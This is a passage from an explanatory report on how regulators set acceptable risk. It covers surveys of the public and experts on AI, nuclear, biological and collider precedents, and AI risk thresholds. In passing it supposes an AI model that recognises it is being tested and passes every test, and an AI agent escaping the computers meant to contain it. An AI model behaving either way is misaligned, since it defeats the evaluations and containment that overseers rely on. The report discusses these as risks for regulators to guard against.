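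Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much the benefit and risk ratings each counted towards overall value when the other stayed the same. Across the statements, benefit had a weight of 0.67 and risk a weight of −0.49, and together they explained 96.5% of the variation in value. A fit that close suggests that the questions overlap. Asking whether something is "useful" is nearly the same as asking whether it is "positive", and the answers had a correlation of 0.90. The weights therefore describe which ratings accompany a favourable opinion of AI, and we can't use them to work out how many deaths people would risk for a cure.

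### Where experts and the public differ

A follow-up, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared the public's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts who responded to the same 71 statements.

| Measure | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average likelihood rating | +13 | +25 |
| Average risk rating | +35 | +19 |
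| Average benefit rating | −5 | +15 |
| Average overall value | −20 | −4 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit, across individuals | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of benefit divided by weight of risk | 1.95 | 3.19 |

Experts saw less risk than the public did and gave it less weight in their overall judgment. If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, that person's overall rating will be about 3.6 points lower, and about 5 extra points of benefit would offset the difference. Between two experts, the overall rating would differ by only 2 points, and 3 extra points of benefit would offset it.

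The weaker correlation between perceived risk and benefit among experts might mean that knowledge helps people judge the two separately, as reflection seemed to in Skagerlund's study. But experts may have gone into AI because they already liked it. Brauner and colleagues also recruited the experts partly through academic contacts, and most worked in Germany, so they may not represent AI experts in general.

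The public thought some of the worst outcomes were more likely than the experts did, including AI destroying humanity and humans losing control of it. Experts thought it more likely that AI would improve our health.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers from around the world in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with British public surveys from 2023. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the public. But the three harms both groups chose most often were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

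This suggests that much of the disagreement is about benefits, although the surveys covered different countries and years. If so, telling people that AI is safer than they think might do little to make them accept its risks. In Jones's economic models, someone who gains nothing from AI should accept no risk from it, and a large minority of the British public seemed to expect to gain nothing.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Only 21% of the public held this mixed view, which doesn't fit an overall feeling that AI is either good or bad.

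O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. But a person's biggest worry needn't be the danger with the highest expected death toll. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. The answers do show that existential risk wasn't what most researchers thought of first in 2024.

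### Warnings about extinction

Existential risk from AI is not foremost in the public's mind. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

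This is surprising if dread drives reactions to risk, because few things should cause more dread than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them.

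They also measured only which messages people preferred. A message could come last and still frighten people, or make them think extinction more likely. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the theme's score a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist.

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied had a different effect, at least on people who chose to attend. After an hour of arguments that AI could cause extinction, their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although 61% didn't change their answer. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little about the subject.

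Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll. So a large majority can agree that extinction matters even though messages about it do little to make people act. This is another reason not to read too much into people's agreement with a statement that requires nothing of them.

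### What risk people would accept

No published survey appears to have asked the public what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for stated benefits. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, similarly complains that pollsters have rarely measured the public's preferences on regulation against the trade-offs involved.

A German study of a much smaller risk comes closest. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 488 people to read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both get legal advice from AI. When they can't agree, another AI system settles the dispute without a human judge. The respondents listed the risks and benefits they saw, rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained their rating.

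The average rating was 3.3 out of 5 for both uses of AI, slightly in favour of the benefits. People who thought AI systems were fair and trustworthy were more likely to accept the risks. Neither how much people thought they knew about AI nor how often they used it made a clear difference. All the measured factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in the ratings, so people's reasons are more informative than their characteristics.

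Many of those reasons concerned human involvement. Some respondents thought only a person could understand the emotional side of a dispute. Others would accept AI if, for example, lawyers supervised it. They were mostly describing the conditions under which they would tolerate the risk, rather than how much risk they would accept.

This is close to what HSE means by tolerating a risk, which depends on trusting that somebody is controlling it properly. The 8 in 10 Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control are asking for much the same thing. But many people lack that trust. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

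A pollster could still ask for a number by applying Fischhoff's 1978 method to AI and asking how many times safer it should be. But many people would probably give the same answer for a 1 in 1,000 risk as for a 1 in a million risk. A better survey might ask people to choose between two plans, such as getting a new class of medicines in five years or in ten, with a lower chance of catastrophe if they wait. It could vary the risk and the delay between respondents. If the choices barely changed when the risk became a thousand times smaller, the regulator would know not to base a limit on them.

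### What a regulator could do with public opinion

Under HSE's framework, societal concerns can justify stricter regulation than the estimated risk alone would, as they did after the canoeing deaths at Lyme Bay. The late 2026 polls are reasonable evidence that Americans have such concerns about AI. This evidence would support stricter controls and more openness about who is in charge, but it can't show where the upper limit of tolerable risk should be.

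Some people are concerned about AI because they think a catastrophe is likely. If a regulator has already included the probability of catastrophe in its risk estimate, it shouldn't add their concern as a separate reason for strictness, because that would count the same risk twice. Concern about unfairness, secrecy or lack of consent can count separately, because no estimate of deaths includes it. Regulators can distinguish these reasons with open questions like those of Kieslich and colleagues, but not with polls that ask only how worried people are.

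Feelings can also make a hazard seem safer than it is. In the first German survey, people who felt more at ease with AI saw less risk in it and more benefit. If most people in a country felt that way, its regulator would receive few complaints, and warnings might seem far-fetched. HSE's numerical limits are useful because they apply however popular an activity is. A regulator can be stricter than the limits when the public is concerned, but it shouldn't allow a risk above them because people like the activity.

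Brauner and colleagues describe a survey of over 10,000 people in eight countries that found mostly worry about AI in the United States, Canada and Australia, and more excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria. More recently, Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Each country can set its own standard for most hazards, but not for extinction, because a model that one country's public welcomes could kill people in countries that would have refused it.

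Asking about risk and benefit separately may not stop people's judgment of one from affecting their judgment of the other. When Skagerlund and colleagues gave the two questions to different groups, the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was just as strong. Giving people information about both seems more promising, since they would have less need to infer one from the other. The experiments by Finucane and Efendic didn't test this, because each text covered only risk or only benefit.

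A citizens' assembly would give people more time, because a randomly chosen group of citizens hears evidence from several sides and discusses it over several days before making recommendations. Kieslich and colleagues argue for including citizens in decisions about acceptable risk, partly because EU law leaves most risk assessment to the companies themselves, though they don't propose an assembly. Their respondents had about 15 minutes and still raised 17 kinds of risk from AI legal advice, including some that experts might overlook, such as users telling the AI only their own side of a dispute.

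At the Harvard event, the moderator raised counterarguments, but the only invited speaker advocated one side, and newcomers to the subject were the most easily persuaded. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the change in their views lasted. To avoid these problems, an assembly on AI would need speakers who disagree about both the danger and the benefits, and the organisers would need to survey its members again months later.

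Organisers could also run several assemblies at once and vary which side speaks first. If the recommendations depended on the order, a regulator should give them little weight. If every assembly asked for similar conditions, such as proof that operators can shut a system down, the regulator could require them without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

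## How regulators have decided when large benefits carried a remote chance of disaster

Governments and scientists have had to decide whether to go ahead with nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, pathogen research and particle colliders. Each promised benefits but carried a chance of disaster that nobody could estimate from experience. For reactors, whose worst accidents would kill a limited number of people, regulators set numerical limits. When a disaster could have spread across the world, they mostly paused the work, left the decision to scientists, or relied on an argument that it could not happen.

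### Sizewell B

In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build Britain's first pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry opened in January 1983 and heard evidence on 340 days, more than any previous planning inquiry in the country. In the Lords debate of 2 March 1987, one peer reported being told that Layfield and his assessors had heard or read some 16 million words (Hansard, 1987).

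The main benefit was economic. Layfield concluded that Britain needed new generating capacity and that the reactor would probably provide it at the lowest cost. The feared event was an uncontrolled release of radioactivity, and the designers aimed to keep its chance below 1 in a million a year. In 1988, a year after the government's decision, HSE put the chance at about 1 in a million a year. After allowing for hazards that analysts could not quantify, it put the chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

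Layfield identified two kinds of disadvantage, the risk to health and safety and the damage to a protected landscape. He required the expected economic benefits to the nation to outweigh both, and judged them "sufficient to justify the risks". He also had good confidence that the station would be safe enough to be tolerable. His report therefore contained both parts of the later HSE framework, a minimum standard of safety and a weighing of benefits, though he combined them by judgment rather than by a formula.

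Some peers disputed the balance. Lord Bruce of Donington asked whether the majority, who lived elsewhere, had a moral right to impose the station on the few thousand people near it. He also asked why Britain should hurry when it had enough coal for 200 to 300 years. Lord Ezra, who had spent much of his career in the coal industry, pointed out that oil and coal prices had roughly halved since the inquiry. He thought the economic case was doubtful if they stayed low. Layfield had assumed that coal would cost $86 a tonne in 2000, but Ezra reported a general expectation of about $50. At Sizewell, the estimate of the benefit went out of date before the estimate of the risk, although people weighing the two tend to worry about the risk estimate.

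Peter Walker, the energy secretary, approved Sizewell B on 12 March 1987. The Chernobyl reactor had exploded in April 1986, more than a year after the inquiry stopped taking evidence. Walker told the Commons that the chief nuclear inspector saw no reason to reconsider Layfield's conclusions (Hansard, 1987). The reasons given were that the Soviet reactor was of a different type, that British stations had to have automatic protection systems, and that Britain had a "superior safety culture". Walker had also checked the economic case against lower coal prices and still found Sizewell B the cheapest option.

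Labour's Stanley Orme replied that the report was out of date on economics and safety, and Tony Benn argued that Parliament should decide by a vote. A Conservative MP said that refusing the station because of Chernobyl would be like refusing to certify Concorde because a DC-3 had crashed. The comparison is fair for the reactor's design but weaker for how operators behave, since those at Chernobyl had removed one safety system after another, and those at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had switched off emergency cooling in 1979 because they misread their instruments. HSE later acknowledged that both accidents had raised concern about whether the same could happen in Britain.

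Besides Walker's consent, the Board needed a licence from the nuclear inspectorate before it could start building, and the inspectorate then had to approve each major stage of construction. So the minister decided whether the country should have the station, while independent inspectors decided whether it was safe enough. Sizewell B has had no serious accident since it began supplying electricity in 1995, but that would be likely even if the true risk were a hundred times the estimate.

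### Comparing a reactor with a flood

When HSE wrote the guidelines that Layfield had asked for, it picked one large reactor accident and compared it with other disasters that society already guarded against, because it had no agreed way of adding up all the harm such accidents might do.

The accident HSE chose would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or eventually. HSE used a range because the death toll would depend on chance conditions such as the weather. As far as it could calculate, an accident that killed 100 people was about as likely as one that killed 1,000, but far larger accidents were substantially less likely.

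The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. The chance of an aircraft crash in Britain killing 500 or more people was also about 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance of a major accident at Canvey Island was about 1 in 5,000. HSE inferred that when society has little choice about a major risk, it will tolerate a yearly chance of up to 1 in 1,000 but would prefer 1 in 5,000 or lower. It then calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors would together be about as likely as the plants at Canvey to kill some hundreds of people. That implies that each reactor has a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 of doing so.

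HSE accepted that floods and reactor accidents are hard to compare. A flood drowns people at once, whereas most victims of a reactor accident would die of cancer years later, and most of the people exposed would come to no harm. But people may dread radiation more than drowning, and a very large release could make land unusable for a long time.

Human error was the least certain part of the estimate. HSE concluded that good design could keep human error and other hard-to-quantify factors together from raising the chance of a large release as much as tenfold. One reason was that modern reactors need no human action for the first half hour after shutting down, so operators have time to think.

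HSE's method shares the weakness that Otway and Cohen found in Starr's, because people can live with a risk they haven't accepted. The Thames Barrier is also an odd precedent for a reactor, because it reduces a natural danger while a reactor adds a new one. The method does let anyone check the comparisons and object to them. It works only if the chosen accident represents most of the danger, as HSE believed it did for reactors. For frontier AI, the largest disasters may account for most of the expected deaths, in which case no moderate-sized accident could represent the total danger.

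HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits, but set the limits itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes British nuclear regulation as overly conservative and recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), the government announced on 13 March 2026 that it supported all 47 of the review's recommendations. The change would make elected politicians answerable for the limit. It would also let a government that wanted more reactors loosen the standard for them.

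### The American safety goals

American regulators used to license reactors by imagining serious accidents and requiring each design to withstand them. They never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC state its safety objectives more clearly.

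In 1980, the NRC's expert advisory committee proposed a trial set of goals. For the risks to individuals and to society, these gave an upper limit that no reactor should exceed and a lower level to aim for. The committee used coal as the benchmark for the risk to society. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. The committee proposed that a reactor producing the same amount of electricity should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. Comparing deaths for the same amount of electricity was a simple way to account for the benefit, since people were going to use the electricity however it was produced.

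The committee gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people quickly by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. The committee also suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death.

The policy the NRC adopted in 1986 was simpler. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The first goal comes to roughly 1 in 2 million a year and the second to roughly 1 in 500,000. The NRC also wanted the risk to society to be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity, but set no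 numerical limit on deaths from a single accident. For further study, it proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation.

The staff then spent years trying to define a "large release". One draft definition was any release that could kill someone off the site, but the Commission wanted one that didn't depend on where a plant stood. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, a practical definition "proved difficult". An AI policy that refers to a "catastrophe" without saying how many people it must kill leaves a similar problem unsolved.

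In 1990 the Commission decided that its numbers should not be licensing standards, because the uncertainties in the risk estimates were too great. Staff were to use them to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. Individual plants had to comply with the regulations, which mostly concerned design and operation. The Commission also endorsed 1 in 10,000 a year as a useful benchmark for the chance of damage to a reactor's core.

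Regulators can at least check such a benchmark for reactors. Power reactors around the world have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and five have had severe meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the NRC's benchmark. Most of the reactors were never subject to American rules, so the record doesn't show that the NRC was wrong about its own plants. It does show that the estimates were not wildly wrong, which nobody can yet say of any estimate for AI.

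The United States may soon drop another part of its approach. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to keep its scientific model of radiation harm but remove the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. Operators that met the dose limits would then have less reason to reduce doses further.

### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar conference

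In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They hoped this would lead to new medicines and a much better understanding of genes. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape and spread from person to person, but nobody could give a meaningful probability of this happening.

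The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in 1974 asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They sorted experiments by their apparent risk, from minimal to high, and matched each level to stricter precautions. They decided that a few kinds of experiment should wait.

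The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned some experiments. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, though other agencies and many companies followed them. They set no limit on the chance of an epidemic, but they specified that no more than 1 in 100 million of one class of weakened bacteria should survive outside the laboratory.

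Scientists had made nearly all the decisions up to then, and some of the public objected. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of local residents heard evidence. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions. The panel was an early version of the citizens' assembly, and its members reached a workable decision, without specialist training, about a danger that experts could not quantify.

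No epidemic followed, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as researchers gained experience. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982. The pause had delayed biologists by only months, and they could resume with the safest experiments and learn from them. Bostrom's case for a short, well-timed pause in AI development relies on similar conditions.

### Research that could start a pandemic

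The gain-of-function research at issue here makes a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Supporters say it helps them recognise threatening natural viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics doubt that the benefits are large and fear that an accident could start a pandemic. Other work with viruses probably caused the 1977 influenza pandemic. That virus was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

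In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. That December, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk. High-containment laboratories in the United States had reported about two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years. Based on models, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infection with a transmissible influenza virus would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year, and they estimated the expected deaths per laboratory-year at between 2,000 and 1.4 million.

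Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done one of the most disputed influenza studies, thought Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate ignored the special precautions there. He calculated that the laboratory would cause a pandemic far less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, the risk was at least 10,000 times what the Canvey limit would allow for a million deaths, but it was well within that limit if Fouchier was right.

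The NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Its final report, about 1,000 pages long, appeared in 2016. Gryphon mostly calculated how much riskier a modified virus would be than existing strains, because there was too little good data on laboratory mistakes to estimate the absolute risk firmly. It assessed the benefits in words rather than numbers. Officials therefore could not subtract the risks from the benefits, even with the most thorough study of its kind.

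US officials turned to case-by-case judgment. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and in December the health department adopted a review process and the NIH lifted the funding pause. Before funding work that was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the department had to conclude that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work equally well. The second condition resembles the ALARP question of what more one could do to reduce the risk. But the policy set no maximum probability and had no equivalent of the first region of HSE's framework, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk. The department reviewed only a handful of projects, and in 2023 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, criticized the policy for not defining "reasonably anticipated".

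By then Covid-19 had made the argument much more bitter, because scientists and governments disagreed about whether the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that covered more pathogens and gave research institutions clearer duties. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime and ended such funding in certain countries. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects. Officials missed the early September deadline for the replacement policy.

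Over a decade, American policy went from a pause to case-by-case review and back to a pause. These changes followed accidents, a pandemic and an election, and no new measurement of the risk explains them, as one would expect when estimates of the risk differ too widely to settle the question.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb considered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that spread around the world. The benefit they sought was winning the war. Only the leaders of a secret military project could have stopped the test, and the public knew nothing about it.

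The Manhattan Project physicists essentially required that igniting the atmosphere be physically impossible. Emil Konopinski and colleagues calculated that a fusion reaction in air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so it would die out. Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, but physicists on the project had done the main calculations earlier. The report also concludes that reactions in steam rising from the oceans would be even less dangerous.

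The report gave no probability of catastrophe, and Kent finds no basis in it for deriving one, which makes Compton's reported limit of three in a million even stranger. Konopinski and colleagues did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and thought further work highly desirable. Kent still considers the analysis fairly definitive. Compton's remark caused no controversy when it appeared in a popular magazine in 1959.

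### The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together. The benefit was knowledge of basic physics. The fear was that the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a lump of a hypothetical kind of matter. If a negatively charged strangelet could exist, and the collider made one that survived long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter, it might absorb nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think such an object could not exist.

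Two groups, led by Wit Busza and Arnon Dar, also looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. If these made dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon long ago, and astronomers should see stars being destroyed too. The groups used the Moon's survival and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate the highest risk consistent with the evidence. The table gives their later figures for the collider's planned ten years, with the deaths each implies for a population of six billion.

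| Basis of the calculation | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Highest expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The physicists at first described these results as very reassuring. Dar's group concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent explains that their figure was consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed within that time. Busza's group wrote that Dar's result was 100 million times below what safety required, but a risk 100 million times higher could well have destroyed the Earth within five years. The first version of the Busza paper also said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin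 of error".

Kent objected that nobody had asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. The physicists had calculated a probability and called it small without a limit to compare it with. Kent argued that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that on ordinary principles of risk analysis, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, though every ALARP calculation for a chemical plant is based on multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill.

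After this criticism, Busza's group removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It relied instead on the theoretical arguments, which it found sufficient on their own. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the collider partly based on the original version, and Brookhaven did not try to have the decision reconsidered. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

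Both sides can be right. The figures in the table are upper bounds, not estimates, and Kent accepts that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory is correct. The collider ran for about 25 years without incident. Kent objected to how people made the decision. Physicists and administrators chose the safety standard as they went along, when the machine already existed and they wanted to use it. Kent recommended agreeing on an acceptable bound beforehand, doing the safety research well in advance, and involving experts with no stake in the experiment. Frontier AI developers that write their own thresholds shortly before releasing a model don't meet any of these conditions.

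### The Large Hadron Collider and the chance of a mistake

CERN faced the same argument over its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create black holes that could swallow the Earth. CERN commissioned safety reviews in 2003 and 2008. The second concluded that the collider posed no danger, mainly because cosmic rays had already produced far more energetic collisions without destroying the Earth or denser objects such as white dwarf stars. Opponents sued in the United States and Europe, but no court stopped the project. The collider started up in 2008, and by 2012 physicists had used it to find the Higgs boson, a particle they had been looking for since the 1960s.

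*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts could handle such cases, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the 2008 review, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. That is much smaller than the chance of winning a one-in-ten-million lottery five times in a row.

No argument can make anybody that confident. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made an arithmetical mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

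P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term contains the experts' figure. If that figure is 10^−40, the second term will almost certainly be far larger, and its size depends on how often arguments of this kind fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* cites a finding that about one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results. Most such errors are probably minor, and a safety review that many physicists have checked should be much more reliable.

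Suppose only 1 such review in 1,000 contains a serious flaw. A collider could still be harmless even if the argument for its safety were flawed, so the chance of disaster would be lower than 1 in 1,000. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were 1 in a million, the total chance would be 1 in a billion, or about eight expected deaths at today's population. That is a small risk by most standards, but it is 10^31 times Mangano's figure.

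Such a flaw affected a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb released about two and a half times as much energy as predicted, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. They were some of the best physicists in the world and had every reason to get the calculation right. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

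The possibility that an argument is flawed has little effect on ordinary safety claims, so it does not undermine every reassurance. If a valve fails once in 1,000 years, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error in the analysis barely matters. The problem becomes serious when the claimed probability is far smaller than the rate at which experts make mistakes, as it must be if the acceptable chance of extinction is 1 in 800 billion.

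If two independent safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But Kent notes that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets were not independent, because the astronomical ones also relied on theory. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, for example by treating several tests as independent evidence of safety when a model that recognised it was being tested could pass them all.

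Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years has the same problem. It is more than twice the age of the universe, and the chance that the calculation left out some kind of accident is much greater than the probability it produced.

### Where regulators used numbers

These decisions largely fit a pattern, which the table shows along with one further case, the plan to bring rock samples back from Mars.

| Decision | Deaths feared | Numerical limit | Who decided |
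| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sizewell B | Hundreds or more, mostly from later cancers | Yes, as a design target | A minister and nuclear inspectors |
| US reactors | Hundreds or more, mostly from later cancers | Yes, as a general goal | An independent commission |
| Genetic engineering | An epidemic of unknown size | Only for the survival of weakened bacteria | Scientists, then a funding agency |
| Gain-of-function research | Up to more than a billion | No | The White House and the health department |
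| First atomic test | Everyone | None that anyone had agreed | Leaders of a secret project |
| Particle colliders | Everyone | No | The laboratories and their funders |
| Mars samples | Unknown, possibly worldwide | Yes, for the escape of a particle | Space agencies |

Bringing samples back from Mars is the clearest exception. Scientists think it very unlikely that the samples would contain anything alive, and less likely still that it could harm life on Earth, but they can't rule it out. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle larger than 0.01 micrometres, about the size of the smallest known viruses, below one in a million. No mission has had to meet the limit so far, and in January 2026 Congress declined to keep funding NASA's existing sample-return programme.

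The panel limited the chance of an escape rather than the chance of a catastrophe. Engineers can test seals and containers, but nobody can test how dangerous a Martian organism would be. The 1976 rule for weakened bacteria worked the same way. The Mars limit would satisfy the slope −1 line for extinction only if a released particle had less than a 1 in 800,000 chance of killing everyone. Many biologists would probably accept that the chance is that low, though they would be relying on judgment. So regulators have sometimes set numerical limits for hazards that could be global, provided they could apply the limit to something measurable. An AI regulator could similarly limit the chance that somebody steals a model, or that an AI agent gets out of the computers it is supposed to stay in.

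Compton's three in a million would be a second exception only if it had been a real limit, which seems unlikely.

The pattern is also weaker in the nuclear cases than it looks. The NRC refused to make its numbers the test for licensing plants, and Layfield and Walker decided by weighing the evidence as a whole. Although the numbers did not determine these decisions, they led engineers to look for weak points and gave critics something specific to dispute.

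The size of the feared disaster may not be the main reason for the difference. Nuclear engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, and they had to satisfy a permanent regulator that could refuse a licence. The colliders were single machines, and the laboratories that wanted to run them commissioned the safety reviews. Most gain-of-function research in the United States depended on agencies that also promoted it. There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Frontier AI resembles the colliders and the pathogen laboratories in all these respects, because the data are poor, the death toll could be global, and developers do much of the judging themselves.

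We also can't conclude from the outcomes that any of these methods was good enough. The atmosphere didn't ignite and the colliders were harmless, but if either case had ended in disaster, nobody would be left to compare them. A method that allowed a 1% chance of extinction each time would very probably have produced the same short list of successes.

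## What AI laws and company policies count as acceptable risk

Kent wanted physicists to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before they had a machine they wanted to switch on. In a similar step, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by estimated risk, by what a model can do, or in other ways, and most chose what a model can do. Lawmakers have since built on the resulting documents.

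### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which nobody may build or release an AI system. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that companies and regulators should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

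Their main argument for risk thresholds is that society cares about harm, and a model's capabilities are only a rough proxy for harm. The danger from a capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. With risk thresholds, a company can apply the same standard to different dangers, whereas a company that sets capability thresholds one by one could accidentally tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from pandemics. A company that sets its limit beforehand also can't look at a finished model's risk and then decide that it is acceptable. And regulators can leave the choice of safeguards to the company, which is useful when the best safeguards change every year.

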